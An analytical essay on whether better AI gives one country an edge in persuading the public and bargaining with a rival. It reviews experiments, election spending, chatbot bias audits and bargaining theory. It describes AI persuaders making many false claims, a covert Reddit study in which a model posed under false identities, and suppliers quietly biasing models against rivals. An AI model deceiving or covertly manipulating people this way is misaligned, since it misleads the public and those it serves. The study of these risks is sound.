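| Human persuaders | Pay and preparation | Human effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 random laypeople | £12 an hour, with £10 extra for the best tenth | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 selected laypeople | £24 an hour, prizes of up to £1,000, a bonus for each conversation, four days' notice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | £140 an hour, prizes of up to £1,000, a week's notice | 6.9 | 5.9 |
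| 56 elite debaters | £30 an hour, the same prizes and bonuses as the selected laypeople, three weeks' notice, about eight hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The selected laypeople were roughly the top tenth of 1,154 people in a four-round persuasion tournament. The median canvasser had held about 10,000 conversations in their career. All the debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. As a group, the debaters chose the questions that everyone argued about. Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated each layperson's and debater's effect separately, and none exceeded AI's average.

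Some of the rules favoured AI. The researchers disabled copying and pasting, and human persuaders couldn't type while waiting for a reply, so they had to compose every message on the spot. A real campaigner could paste in a prepared answer. The persuaders were also strangers to their audience, and Hackenburg and colleagues caution that AI's lead might not hold against people whom the audience already knows and trusts.

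People can change a survey answer without giving anything up, so the fourth experiment asked them for money. Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, competed with 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a fundraising firm whose team had raised £824,297 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to the charity. The AI raised more than the canvassers, both because more people donated and because those who did gave more, but its lead was less than 20 pence per person. People may give away a small bonus much more readily than they would change their vote or give up part of their wages.

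### Speed and the number of claims

AI's lead seems to come mainly from how much it can write. In the first experiment, its replies averaged 294 words and took less than a second, while the debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds.

To try to close the gap, Hackenburg and colleagues invited 43 of the debaters back for about eight hours with a coaching tool. The tool let them practise against the AI, see which of their own conversations had worked, and read what the AI would have written in their place. Their average effect rose by about one point to 9.7, an increase that could be due to chance, and the AI still led them by 4.1 points. When the researchers limited the AI to writing at roughly the debaters' speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

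The restricted AI made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation, compared with about 37 for the unrestricted AI. Participants found the restricted AI's arguments weaker and felt they had learned less from it. They also enjoyed the conversations less and felt less understood, but these declines were only about half as large. Across the groups in the first two experiments, the average number of claims accounted for nearly 90% of the differences in persuasive effect. These results fit the idea that AI persuades better than people because it can supply more facts.

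But the number of claims probably doesn't fully explain persuasiveness. Coaching raised the debaters' claims by 54%, or 1.6 per conversation, which implies a rise from about three to between four and five. They were still as persuasive as a restricted AI that made about 12, so humans may persuade in ways that a count of claims misses. The restriction also changed the AI's speed, reply length and number of claims at once, so part of AI's usual advantage could come from long, instant replies that look like expertise.

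Speed and volume wouldn't give either rival an advantage if both have AI. Any modern chatbot can write 300 words in a few seconds, so Norland would need some other advantage to win an argument against Velia.

### What a better model adds

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues provide more direct evidence on how much a better model is worth, because they compared AI systems with one another. They measured 17 models of very different sizes, before adding any training aimed at persuasion, and found that persuasiveness grew slowly with the computing power used to train a model. Their results imply roughly:

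effect ≈ 10.6 + 1.6 × log₁₀(C / C₀)

C is the computing power used to train the model, and C₀ is the amount used for a leading model in the first half of 2025. A model trained with ten times C₀ would have an effect of about 12.2 points, and one trained with a tenth of C₀ about 9. Norland would have to use a hundred times as much computing power as Velia to gain 3.2 points. Even this could overstate the advantage, since the researchers found no reliable benefit from size among the companies' own finished models.

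How developers refined a model after its initial training mattered more than its size. Two versions of GPT-4o, from August 2024 and March 2025, were about the same size, but the later one was 3.5 points more persuasive. It also did better than GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, which were probably much larger. A company that found a better way to refine its models and kept it private could therefore gain more than it would from a huge increase in computing power.

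Weaker actors can refine models too. Researchers trained a second model to predict which of several possible replies would be most persuasive. With its help, Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that anyone can download, became at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A poor rival could probably use similar methods to stay within a few points of a rich one in persuasiveness.

A large collection of personal data may be less useful to Norland for persuasion than people have often feared, though better ways of using it could still appear. Giving the models information about a participant, such as age, politics and initial opinion, increased their persuasive effect by only 0.4 points on average. Instructing the models to give facts and evidence worked better than any of the psychological strategies the researchers tried, including storytelling and appeals to the listener's own moral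 values.

An AI company may have another advantage even if its models are no more persuasive than anyone else's. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that if both sides in a dispute use the same supplier, the supplier can decide which positions its models will argue for. If Velia's government relied on Norland's systems to write its replies, Norland could weaken those replies slightly or have the systems decline to discuss the sea border.

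### Persuasiveness and accuracy

The factual claims that made AI persuasive weren't always true. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues used a model with web search to check 466,769 claims from about 91,000 conversations. The model rated 81% of the claims as accurate, and its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers. But accuracy tended to fall as persuasiveness rose. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to concentrate on facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions.

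The researchers also estimated the effect of combining the most persuasive methods they had tested. It would average 15.9 points overall and 26.1 points among people who initially disagreed. About 30% of the claims would be inaccurate, nearly twice the usual 16%.

The false claims were probably a side effect of making so many claims overall. Telling one large model to invent information made it less accurate but no more persuasive. Conversations with more false claims weren't more persuasive either, once the researchers controlled for the total number of claims. "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth," David Rand, one of the paper's authors, told Science News in *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. An honest campaign could in principle do just as well if it had enough true things to say. Norland would struggle to do this because Velia defaulted on only one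 port contract, and an AI that needs dozens of criticisms will soon run out of accurate ones.

In the 2026 experiments, people barely noticed when claims were inaccurate. Some models were more accurate than the human persuaders and others were far less accurate, but an actor interested only in results would have no reason to choose the accurate ones.

These findings make it harder to distinguish persuasion from manipulation, because nobody can properly check 37 claims in 15 minutes. If a third of them are false, the AI has deceived its audience, whether or not anyone running the campaign decided to lie.

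### Voters and candidates

People may give up an opinion about the pension age more easily than their support for a politician. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) tested whether chatbots could change that support during real election campaigns in the United States, Canada and Poland. According to Scimex's *Can AI chatbots be used to influence voters?*, 2,306 Americans rated how likely they were to vote for Donald Trump or Kamala Harris in 2024, and the researchers randomly assigned each a chatbot that argued for one of the two. The conversations lasted about six minutes (Bailey and Torres, 2025, *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*).

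Smithsonian Magazine reports that Trump supporters who talked to the pro-Harris chatbot moved almost four points towards her, and Harris supporters who talked to the pro-Trump chatbot moved more than two points towards him. People who already agreed with their chatbot became only slightly firmer in their views. In the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, the chatbots shifted candidate ratings by about ten points. According to the paper's abstract, these effects were larger than researchers usually find for video adverts. A shift in ratings doesn't necessarily change a vote, though, and most of the Trump supporters who moved towards Harris presumably still supported Trump.

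The difference between the countries may reflect how much voters already knew. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which information about a candidate had more effect on voters who knew less about them. Few Americans can have lacked information about Trump by November 2024. If this is the explanation, Norland could find it easier to influence foreigners who have hardly thought about Velia than to influence Velia's own citizens, who know it well.

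Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, so its effect didn't depend on surprise. Nature Asia (2025), a site run by the journal's publisher, says this also makes it unclear whether the results would carry over to real politics. Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai, whose commentary *AI chatbots can persuade voters* accompanied the study, warn in the same article that models have more information on some subjects than others, so they can spread more falsehoods on one side of a contest even when instructed to be truthful. A party could gain or lose from this without knowing it.

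### How long the effects last

Most of the change in people's opinions soon wore off. When Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues questioned participants again a month later, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained. In the election experiments, about a third remained after more than a month, according to a summary of *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*.

The longest follow-up comes from Hackenburg and colleagues' contest between AI and human experts. They asked participants for their opinions again in September 2026, after a median of ten months, and AI's average effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effects had also faded substantially. Participants in the donation experiment received another £1 about four and a half months after their conversation, and the researchers could no longer detect any effect on how much they gave.

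About 15% of AI's original effect on opinions remained after ten months. That is a small share, but far more than the 0.01% that would remain if the effect shrank by 60% every month. The 60% and 15% figures come from different experiments, so they don't trace a single curve, but they suggest that most of the effect fades quickly and a small part lasts much longer. The ten-month figure calls for some caution because the follow-up wasn't preregistered, and the participants who answered may have differed from those who didn't.

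How much the fading matters depends on when the actor needs the support. A party needs it only until the polls close, so one conversation the evening before the vote could help it more than a dozen in the spring. Norland's campaign lasted two years. It would have had to keep reaching the same people, or persuade a government to do something lasting, such as dropping a trade agreement, while opinion was still on its side. Repeated conversations might sustain or strengthen the effect, but Hackenburg and colleagues say this still needs testing.

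### Warnings, foreign rivals and officials

A rival under attack could tell people not to trust the AI. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, tested this with 2,144 Americans who each discussed a mistaken belief they held about economic policy with ChatGPT. Beforehand, some saw a short message saying that the model was biased against their party. ChatGPT still partly corrected the beliefs of those who saw the message, but its effect was 28% smaller than in a neutral comparison group.

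The message also made people less willing to use AI. That could matter more than the smaller effect, because a chatbot can't persuade people who don't use it. The participants saw the warning only once, whereas Velia's leaders could repeat one like it for months. But they would be warning people about a foreign country's AI, and might have less credibility abroad than an American politician has with his own voters.

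None of these experiments tried to make people hostile to a particular foreign country or company. The closest question in the 2026 experiments was whether Britain should support a peace deal in which Ukraine gave up territory, which concerns British policy more than opinions of Russia or Ukraine. The election experiments involved named opponents, so they are more relevant to a party trying to beat a domestic rival. But the chatbots argued for a candidate, and moving someone towards Mark Carney is different from convincing them that a neighbouring state can't be trusted. National loyalty might make people resist such an argument, or ignorance might make them accept it. It is also uncertain whether a company could turn the public against a competitor.

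The experiments also provide little evidence about officials. The participants were voters and other ordinary adults with no responsibility for the policies under discussion. A trade minister deciding whether to renew an agreement with Velia has advisers, a department that can check the facts, and a career to protect. In the 2026 experiments, AI's lead over humans was 7.0 points among participants with relatively little knowledge of the issue and 5.4 among those with relatively more. If the lead continued to shrink as knowledge increased, it would be smaller with a minister, but the experiments included nobody with a minister's knowledge or reasons for caution.

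## Whether AI persuasion can turn a public against a rival

Researchers could pay people to take part in their experiments, but a campaign against a rival has to find its own audience, and it succeeds only if people later do something that hurts the rival. To turn the public of a neighbouring country against Velia, Norland would have to:

1. reach people with something about Velia;
2. hold their attention long enough to make a case;
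3. change what they think;
4. keep the change from fading before it matters;
5. do all this while Velia replies;
6. get the new attitudes to affect a vote or a government's decision.

AI's measured lead over human experts is in the third step, and failure at any other step can cancel out that advantage. To account for this, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) borrowed political scientist John Zaller's distinction between receiving a message and accepting it. They used two survey experiments and a simulated campaign to compare the cost of persuading voters with chatbots and with ordinary campaigning. According to Simon, they estimated that AI costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional methods. A campaign with $1 million could therefore persuade between 13,000 and 21,000 people instead of 10,000. The saving is modest even though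 AI makes the conversation itself almost free. Most of the remaining cost presumably comes from getting people to take part, and a better model may do little to reduce it.

### What a campaign could add up to

Suppose Norland gets 5% of the neighbouring country's adults to have one conversation about Velia. Suppose also that the conversation works as well as AI did in the 2026 experiments, with an effect of 12.9 points at once and 1.9 points ten months later. If nobody else changes their mind, then:

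average shift = share of the public reached × effect on each person

The average opinion moves by 0.05 × 12.9, or about 0.65 points, and only about 0.1 points remain after ten months. Other combinations of reach and repetition give these results:

| Share reached | Conversations each | Shift at once (points) | Shift after ten months (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 0.13 | 0.02 |
| 5% | 1 | 0.65 | 0.10 |
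| 5% | 3 | 1.94 | 0.29 |
| 15% | 1 | 1.94 | 0.29 |
| 50% | 1 | 6.45 | 0.95 |

The row with three conversations assumes that they happen close together and that each has the full effect, so talking to 5% of the public three times does as much as talking to 15% once. People who have already heard the best arguments would probably move less the next time. If each conversation had half the effect of the one before, three would shift the average by 1.13 points instead of 1.94. Someone who starts at 50 on the scale can fall by at most 50 points, so talking to 5% of the public can't lower the average by more than 2.5 points, however often Norland does it.

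Reach therefore matters most when a campaign is working towards a fixed date, and repetition matters more when the effect has to last.

The quality of the model matters much less than either. According to the formula from the 2025 experiments, training a model with a hundred times as much computing power adds about 3.2 points to its effect. This would raise the shift from 0.65 to 0.81 points, which Norland could also achieve with the weaker model by reaching 6.2% of the public instead of 5%. If Velia reached as many people as Norland with the weaker model, and its effect could simply be subtracted from Norland's, Norland would have a net gain of 0.16 points.

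All these figures are points on an attitude scale, not votes. If the neighbouring country held a referendum on its trade agreement with Velia, a voter whose support had fallen from 80 to 67 would still vote for the agreement, but one whose support had fallen from 55 to 42 might vote against it. If a tenth of the people Norland reached were close enough to the middle to switch sides, 0.5% of the public would change their vote. The gap between the two sides would then change by one percentage point, which could decide a very close referendum. But most governments never put a trade agreement to a public vote, and a minister would have little reason to notice a shift of 0.65 points in the public's opinion of Velia.

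### Evidence from outside experiments

Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that AI's success at persuading people in experiments has not carried over to the real world. His main evidence is the November 2026 US midterm elections. By his account, campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements. Republicans did about 90% of this spending and lost heavily. If the advertisements had worked, he would have expected a late swing that helped Republicans beat their polls. In key races, however, the polls had underestimated Democrats by about four points.

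These results are weak evidence against AI persuasion. Republicans might have lost by more without the advertisements, and AI-generated advertisements give viewers no chance to ask questions or raise objections. If the advertisements changed minds before the last polls, those polls would already have included the effect. A polling error of four points would also hide a shift of the size in the table above. We would expect the same election results if AI persuades nobody or if it persuades people well but seldom gets to talk to them.

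Tadepalli's figures on text messages are more informative. Some campaigns used chatbots to exchange texts with voters, and one reported that only 1.7% of the voters it targeted replied. Even if those who replied were persuaded as much as people in the experiments, the average targeted voter would move by 0.22 points. Between 10% and 20% of those who replied stayed engaged for an hour or more. That is more than four times as long as the typical conversation in the 2026 experiments, so although Tadepalli isn't impressed, the chatbot seems to have held some people's attention quite well. Its problem was getting voters to reply in the first place.

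He also considers covert foreign campaigns. OpenAI's first report on operations that used ChatGPT described five of them, and none scored above 2 on the Breakout Scale, a six-point measure of how far a campaign spreads beyond its own accounts. Many operations had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying. The report dates from 2024, when models were much weaker, and covers only operations that OpenAI had caught. More recently, the Midas Project found hundreds of fake accounts arguing that Nvidia should be allowed to sell chips to China. Tadepalli doubts that they changed anyone's mind, though this is only his impression.

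Tadepalli thinks experiments are "easy-mode persuasion". Participants volunteer their attention, whereas a canvasser has to win it at the door. Participants also probably don't hold their views very strongly, and they treat the AI as a trusted source by default.

In a similar assessment published by Forethought, *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, Linch (2026) estimates that AI's overall persuasive ability lies somewhere between that of the median human and that of the median professional, such as a salesperson making sales or a diplomat negotiating. This ability includes attracting attention, building relationships, inventing ideologies and deceiving people, as well as winning arguments.

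The contests with debaters and canvassers are the main evidence for the upper end of Linch's range. Linch thinks the researchers overstated the significance of the small donations, but also suspects that experiments don't show everything a model can do. When OpenAI had contractors rate arguments in the style of ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds, GPT-4o's arguments did better than about 78% of the human ones. Researchers in Zurich then secretly ran the same model on the forum, where it seems to have outperformed about 98% of users. It posted under false identities, including that of a rape victim. Linch calls the study unethical but thinks the lying made it more realistic, because someone using AI for illegitimate ends would lie too.

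Linch still gives more weight to how little AI persuasion there seems to be in the world, and holds the estimate with moderate uncertainty.

The Zurich study is good evidence that AI can persuade people who aren't paid volunteers. But it also supports Tadepalli's explanation, because people who post on ChangeMyView have asked strangers to argue with them, so the researchers didn't have to win their attention.

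Tadepalli treats attention as an obstacle that experiments remove, whereas Linch counts getting attention as part of persuasive ability, so an AI that nobody listens to scores badly. This difference matters for Norland. If getting attention is a skill, better models may learn it, and an AI lead could become worth much more than it is now. If attention is scarce because people have only so many hours in a day, better models on every side would mostly make it harder to get. A reply rate of 1.7% is consistent with either explanation.

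### How AI companies fought the midterms

AI companies had strong reasons to influence the midterms, since the next Congress could decide how to regulate them. The influence that reporters documented came from money, although these companies also had the best access to persuasive AI.

Two networks of super PACs, groups that can raise and spend unlimited sums on US elections, took opposite sides on AI regulation. Leading the Future wanted light federal regulation. Its donors included OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Public First supported stricter oversight. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* reports that Anthropic gave half of the $80 million that one Public First group had raised, and that money linked to Leading the Future paid for television advertisements, text messages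 and mailshots in 36 races.

Many of the advertisements could have come from any industry. One, described in the Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026), praises an Oregon Democrat for standing up to drug companies and fighting for local jobs. The AI companies have stressed that the groups are independent of them.

The results make it hard to say what the money achieved. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that Leading the Future spent at least $54 million and 41 of its 48 candidates won, though many of them were in safe seats. Public First spent over $63 million and 10 of its 17 candidates won. The two networks opposed each other in a New York primary, where Public First spent $15 million supporting Alex Bores, who had written the state's AI law, and Leading the Future spent $8 million against him. Bores lost, even though Public First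 spent nearly twice as much as Leading the Future on the race.

Both networks then largely stopped backing candidates directly in the general election, as Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler report in *Dems made Big Tech a foil*. Several Democrats won in states such as Texas and Ohio by appealing to voters' unease about data centres. In NBC's exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good. The industry with the world's most persuasive AI had therefore failed to make the public like AI, although one part of it was campaigning for tighter rules and may have benefited from the public's worries.

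Spending records can't show whether a company made its chatbot slightly biased, or whether consultants used AI to write the mailshots. A survey in summer 2026 found that 87% of campaigns and political strategists used AI in their work, according to Marketplace's *Candidates campaign for AI attention*. The companies may well have both paid for voters' attention and used AI to help write what voters saw.

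### When the supplier shapes the answers

The owner of a popular chatbot already has people's attention. Marketplace describes a candidate for the board of a Denver transit district who learned that chatbots had little information about the office he was running for. He posted profiles of himself and his opponents on Ballotpedia, an election information website, so that the chatbots could find the race. A candidate can supply information, but the chatbot's owner can influence how the model uses it.

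If half the adults in the neighbouring country used a chatbot from Norland, it would need to lower each user's opinion of Velia by only 1.3 points to match the campaign in the earlier calculation. The effect of a single conversation wouldn't need to last for months, because users come back week after week.

Users may not do much to resist AI persuasion. An opinion article in The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, cites a Pew Research Center study of 900 American adults, who clicked on a source inside an AI summary only 1% of the time. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which people discussed questions such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. A language model wrote all the replies, but some participants thought they were talking to a person. Those who thought they were talking to an AI argued less and were persuaded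 more. Many regarded an AI's opinions as fixed, so they saw little point in arguing back. People might argue harder about a neighbouring country than about when to exercise, though someone who asks a chatbot for the facts about Velia doesn't expect an argument.

The owner can also influence what people say to each other. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues, 2026) studies AI tools that rewrite social media posts or explain them to readers. The researchers gave nine language models human-written arguments and posts on 13 disputed topics and told them to preserve the writer's voice and meaning. They scored every text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour) and subtracted the original score from the new one.

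Models from all five families tested pushed the texts in particular directions. The Oxford Internet Institute's summary says they tended to push towards gun control, marijuana legalisation and feminism, and against atheism and the death penalty. These shifts appeared even though the researchers' main analysis left out any rewritten post that had changed sides. A writer who mildly supported gun control would get back a post that supported it more firmly, and might not notice the difference.

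Models' stated opinions are an unreliable guide to this bias. They correlated only moderately with the direction of the models' rewriting (r = 0.41), and on atheism the two pointed in opposite directions. An owner could easily change the bias by adding a political viewpoint to the model's instructions. When Tsirtsis and colleagues did this, the results moved in the expected direction. For example, the bias in favour of abortion weakened as the viewpoint became more conservative, and eventually reversed.

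The team found a similar effect in a real product. The social media platform X has an "Explain this post" button that gives readers context written by its AI model, Grok. X publishes the instructions behind the button, so the researchers could recreate it. They used it on 39 posts supporting abortion rights and 39 opposing them, which produced 1,170 statements. When a post supported abortion rights, 35% of Grok's statements agreed with it and 10% disagreed. When a post opposed them, most agreed and 4% disagreed. The researchers estimated that Grok was 24 percentage points more likely to agree with a post if it opposed abortion rights, with a 95% interval from 9 to 38.

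They then removed X's four guidelines one at a time. One guideline, which called for insights "challenging mainstream narratives", accounted for most of the gap. Without it, the researchers could no longer detect a bias in either direction. The guideline's quoted wording doesn't mention abortion, so X may not have intended this result. This matters for Norland because a single sentence in a model's instructions was enough to change what readers saw about a subject on which they disagree deeply.

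The audit covered 78 posts on one topic and used another AI model to classify which side each statement took. Tsirtsis and colleagues measured only what the models wrote, not whether it changed readers' minds.

### How far a small bias might spread

To estimate the effect on public opinion, the researchers turned to a mathematical model and computer simulations. They started from the Friedkin–Johnsen model, which has some support from experiments with people. In this model, everyone repeatedly adjusts their opinion to a mixture of what they originally thought and what they hear from others:

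new opinion = λ × original opinion + (1 − λ) × average opinion heard from others

Here λ is stubbornness. A person with λ = 1 never changes, and a person with λ close to 0 almost entirely follows the people around them. The researchers' addition is an AI that alters each opinion x before anyone else hears it:

opinion others hear = m × x + (1 − m) × ν

The AI keeps a share m of the speaker's opinion and replaces the rest with ν, its neutral point. Tsirtsis and colleagues compare the AI to an "invisible neighbor" who talks to everyone and whose opinion never changes.

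Let B be the average change that the AI would make to people's original opinions if they passed through it once. If everyone is equally stubborn and influence is evenly balanced across the network, the average opinion eventually shifts by:

B × (1 − λ) / (λ + (1 − λ)(1 − m))

Suppose everyone in the neighbouring country posts through Norland's AI, and their average opinion of Velia is 0.5, where 0 is hostile and 1 is friendly. The AI gives 90% weight to the opinion people write and 10% to its neutral point of 0.3, which makes the average post 0.02 more hostile, or 2 points on a scale of 100. With λ = 0.3, the public ends up 3.8 points more hostile, nearly twice the original bias. The shift is 9.5 points with λ = 0.1 but only 1.25 with λ = 0.6, so a stubborn population can shift by less than the original bias.

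The researchers simulated a network using real connections among about 80,000 Twitter users, but invented the users' opinions. They applied a rewriting bias they had measured in one of Google's models. When 60% of users always posted through the AI, the average opinion on abortion shifted by up to 8.9 times the one-off bias. The shift was largest when the public was almost evenly divided and the AI favoured the smaller side.

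This multiplier comes from a simulation, so it may not hold for Norland's campaign. Real people don't run every post through the same AI, and they also hear from newspapers, relatives and politicians. The simulation included no second AI with an opposing bias and no replies from a government like Velia's. It does show how a bias too small to matter in any single post could have a larger effect, provided that people are easily influenced and many of them use the tool. Even popular tools can be withdrawn, however. LinkedIn discontinued its AI rewriting shortly after the researchers submitted their paper, having offered it for more than two years.

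### A gap in European law

Tsirtsis and colleagues argue that European Union law does little to prevent this kind of influence. The EU's AI Act requires developers to document and test general-purpose models, but doesn't clearly require them to check whether a model pushes people's writing in one direction. Developers of the largest models must also reduce "systemic risks". The researchers think a slight bias in someone's post is unlikely to qualify, because the Act focuses on things like illegal content and disinformation. The Act's strict rules for high-risk systems cover AI intended to influence an election or referendum, but a tool for improving posts has no such declared purpose. The duty to label AI-generated text is also narrow and would seldom apply to a platform.

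The Digital Services Act requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to deal with risks to elections and public debate. A regulator could invoke it against a biased writing tool, but the researchers believe this law is also inadequate. In any case, they doubt that the EU could enforce its rules effectively in the current geopolitical climate.

These rules would be even harder to apply to a bias against a foreign rival. Norland's chatbot could make people think slightly worse of Velia without affecting any election or making a false statement.

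### Equal access and control of the model

If Norland and Velia have equally persuasive AI, reach the same people and have equally good material, their campaigns should roughly cancel out. But equal AI doesn't remove other advantages. If Norland can afford to reach 10% of the public and Velia only 5%, Norland comes out 0.65 points ahead. Restructured News' *Believe Me* similarly argues that access to AI, which most people in many ways already have, matters less than who controls the "last mile" between people and information.

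Equal access can even increase the supplier's power, as it would if Velia used Norland's model to write its replies. If both governments use a model from a company in a third country, neither has an advantage over the other, but the company gains some influence over both.

Competition between suppliers limits this power, since people can compare answers and switch chatbots. Competition works better against a deliberate bias than an accidental one. The models in Tsirtsis and colleagues' study mostly shared the same biases, perhaps because their developers trained them on much of the same text, so switching between them would have made little difference. But other companies' models would probably lack a bias against Velia that Norland had added on purpose.

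Velia could also run a freely downloadable model on its own computers. Norland would then have no control over how Velia writes its replies. But if people in the neighbouring country kept asking Norland's chatbot about Velia, Norland would still influence the answers they got.

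## How better AI could win concessions in bargaining

Velia lost two trade agreements because of Norland's publicity campaign, but it gave up its defence pact in negotiations. An AI lead could help Norland negotiate by changing what the two sides gain from a deal and what each would have without one, or by making Norland's negotiators more skilful. Economists have precise theories of how a side's circumstances affect the terms it gets, whereas most bargaining experiments with AI test skill.

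### Splitting the value of a deal

In *The Bargaining Problem* (1950), the mathematician John Nash asked how two rational parties would split the value of an agreement. He required that the split waste nothing and treat parties in identical positions identically. It also shouldn't depend on the units in which each side measures its gains, or change if somebody removes an option that the parties wouldn't have chosen anyway. Only one rule meets all these conditions, which is to choose the agreement that makes the product of the two sides' gains as large as possible:

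(x₁ − o₁) × (x₂ − o₂)

Here x is what a side gets from the agreement and o is its outside option. If the sides can divide the value however they like, as they can with money, each gets its outside option plus half the surplus:

x₁ = o₁ + (V − o₁ − o₂) / 2

Suppose that a deal between Norland and Velia is worth 100 in total and that each would have 20 without it. The surplus is 60, and if they split it equally, each side gets 20 + 30 = 50. Now suppose AI raises what Norland would have without a deal to 60, perhaps because Norland can produce for itself most of what it wanted from Velia. The surplus shrinks to 20, so Norland gets 70 and Velia gets 30. If AI also raises the total value of the deal to 150, the surplus is 70, so Norland gets 95 and Velia gets 55.

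Velia is then better off than it was at the start, when it got 50, but its share of the total has fallen from 50% to 37%. Two further cases help to show why:

| Change | Joint value | Norland's outside option | Velia's outside option | Norland gets | Velia gets | Velia's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 20 | 20 | 50 | 50 | 50% |
| Norland's outside option rises | 100 | 60 | 20 | 70 | 30 | 30% |
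| Joint value rises too | 150 | 60 | 20 | 95 | 55 | 37% |
| Only joint value rises | 150 | 20 | 20 | 75 | 75 | 50% |
| Everything changes, and Velia's outside option falls | 150 | 60 | 10 | 100 | 50 | 33% |

In every row, the gap between what the two sides get equals the gap between their outside options. With outside options of 60 and 20, Norland ends up 40 ahead with or without a deal, although a more valuable deal brings Velia's share closer to half. Velia falls behind because Norland's position improved before the talks, not because of the deal itself. Refusing to sign would leave Velia with 20 instead of 55.

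Signing does more harm if the concession weakens Velia in the next negotiation. If leaving the defence pact reduced Velia's outside option from 20 to 10, Velia would get 50 next time and lose its absolute gain. Norland's publicity campaign could have the same effect. Each point the campaign took from Velia's outside option would reduce what Velia gets in the deal by half a point.

How much Velia should mind a smaller share depends on what it wants the value for. A country that mainly wants better hospitals should prefer 55 to 50. But Kenneth Waltz argued in *Theory of International Politics* (1979) that when states feel insecure, they also ask who will gain more, because a partner may use its larger gain against them. People may resist lopsided terms even when their security isn't at stake. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025), which compares people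 with AI agents in a trading game, reports that the people seemed to follow unwritten rules of fairness. Velia's voters might therefore reject a split of 95 to 55 that its ministers would accept, even though refusing would leave the country 35 worse off.

### The cost of waiting

Nash's rule gives only the result of a negotiation. The economist Ariel Rubinstein modelled the talks themselves in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model* (1982). Two sides take turns proposing a split, and each refusal delays the deal by a round. A side's discount factor, d, is the fraction of the deal's value it keeps after waiting one round. A side with a discount factor of 0.9 loses a tenth of the remaining value each round.

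A sensible proposer offers the other side just enough to make waiting pointless. Let x be the share that side 1 keeps when it proposes, and y the share that side 2 keeps when it proposes. Side 2 could refuse and get y a round later, which is worth d₂y to it now, so side 1 offers exactly that. Side 2 offers d₁x for the same reason. This gives two equations, 1 − x = d₂y and 1 − y = d₁x, and solving them gives the first proposer's share:

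x = (1 − d₂) / (1 − d₁d₂)

If both discount factors are 0.9, the first proposer gets about 53%. If the proposer's is 0.99 and the other side's is 0.9, the proposer gets about 92%. If these values are swapped, so that the other side is more patient, the proposer gets only 9%. Making offers more quickly, so that less value is lost between them, would almost remove the advantage of going first, but the patient side would still get about 91%.

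An AI lead could make Norland more patient by making it richer and giving it plenty of other customers. Each month of delay hurts Velia if its hospitals are short of staff or its ministers face an election.

Rubinstein's model also casts some doubt on the 95 to 55 split. Rubinstein, Ken Binmore and other economists showed in the 1980s that an outside option may not help a side that can use it only by walking out for good. If Norland and Velia are equally patient and exchange offers quickly, each can get half by staying at the table. When the deal is worth 100, Norland's outside option of 60 is more than half, so Velia has to offer 60 but need not offer 70. When the deal is worth 150, half is 75, which is more than 60, so Norland has no reason to leave and each side gets 75. Nash's figures fit better if Norland enjoys its alternative while the talks continue, or if the talks could collapse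 at any time. Norland would probably keep using its own AI throughout the talks, which favours Nash's figures, but a country that had to abandon Velia for another partner would be closer to Binmore's case.

In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) tested how AI agents respond to patience. They used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba to run 9,840 negotiations in which one agent bought goods from another. Only the buyer knew whether demand would be high or low. The agents had up to ten rounds to agree on a quantity and a payment, and their instructions gave both sides' discount factors, which measure patience.

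The more patient side did better, but by less than theory predicts. When the seller's discount factor was 0.9 and the buyer's was 0.4, the buyer should have received about 13% of the surplus but received 40%. With the discount factors reversed, the buyer should have received 91% but received 71%. All nine models moved the result towards an even split. The variables that Liang and Xu compared in this part of the study explained only about 15% of the variation in how the agents divided the surplus, and patience accounted for 90% of that explained variation. The rest came from other sources, including differences between companies' models.

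Someone who bargains through an AI agent can also tell it to act more patient than they really are. When delay moderately reduced a deal's value to the seller (a true discount factor of 0.7), seven of the nine models earned more on average if their instructions overstated the factor as 0.9. But the buyer was also told the false figure as fact, whereas Velia would have good reason to doubt Norland if it claimed to be in no hurry.

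### What AI could add at the table

Nash and Rubinstein both assumed that each side knows what the other would settle for, but real negotiators have to guess. If Norland knew that Velia would accept anything above 20, and could make one final offer, it could keep nearly 130 of the 150. AI might help Norland guess better by studying Velia's budgets, past agreements and ministers' speeches. But if Norland guessed slightly too low and offered 19, Velia would refuse and Norland would be left with 60.

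AI could also design better agreements. Most negotiations cover several issues, and both sides gain if each gives way on what it cares about least. For example, Velia might accept a technical standard that matters little to it but is worth a great deal to Norland's exporters, and in return Norland could train Velia's doctors at almost no cost.

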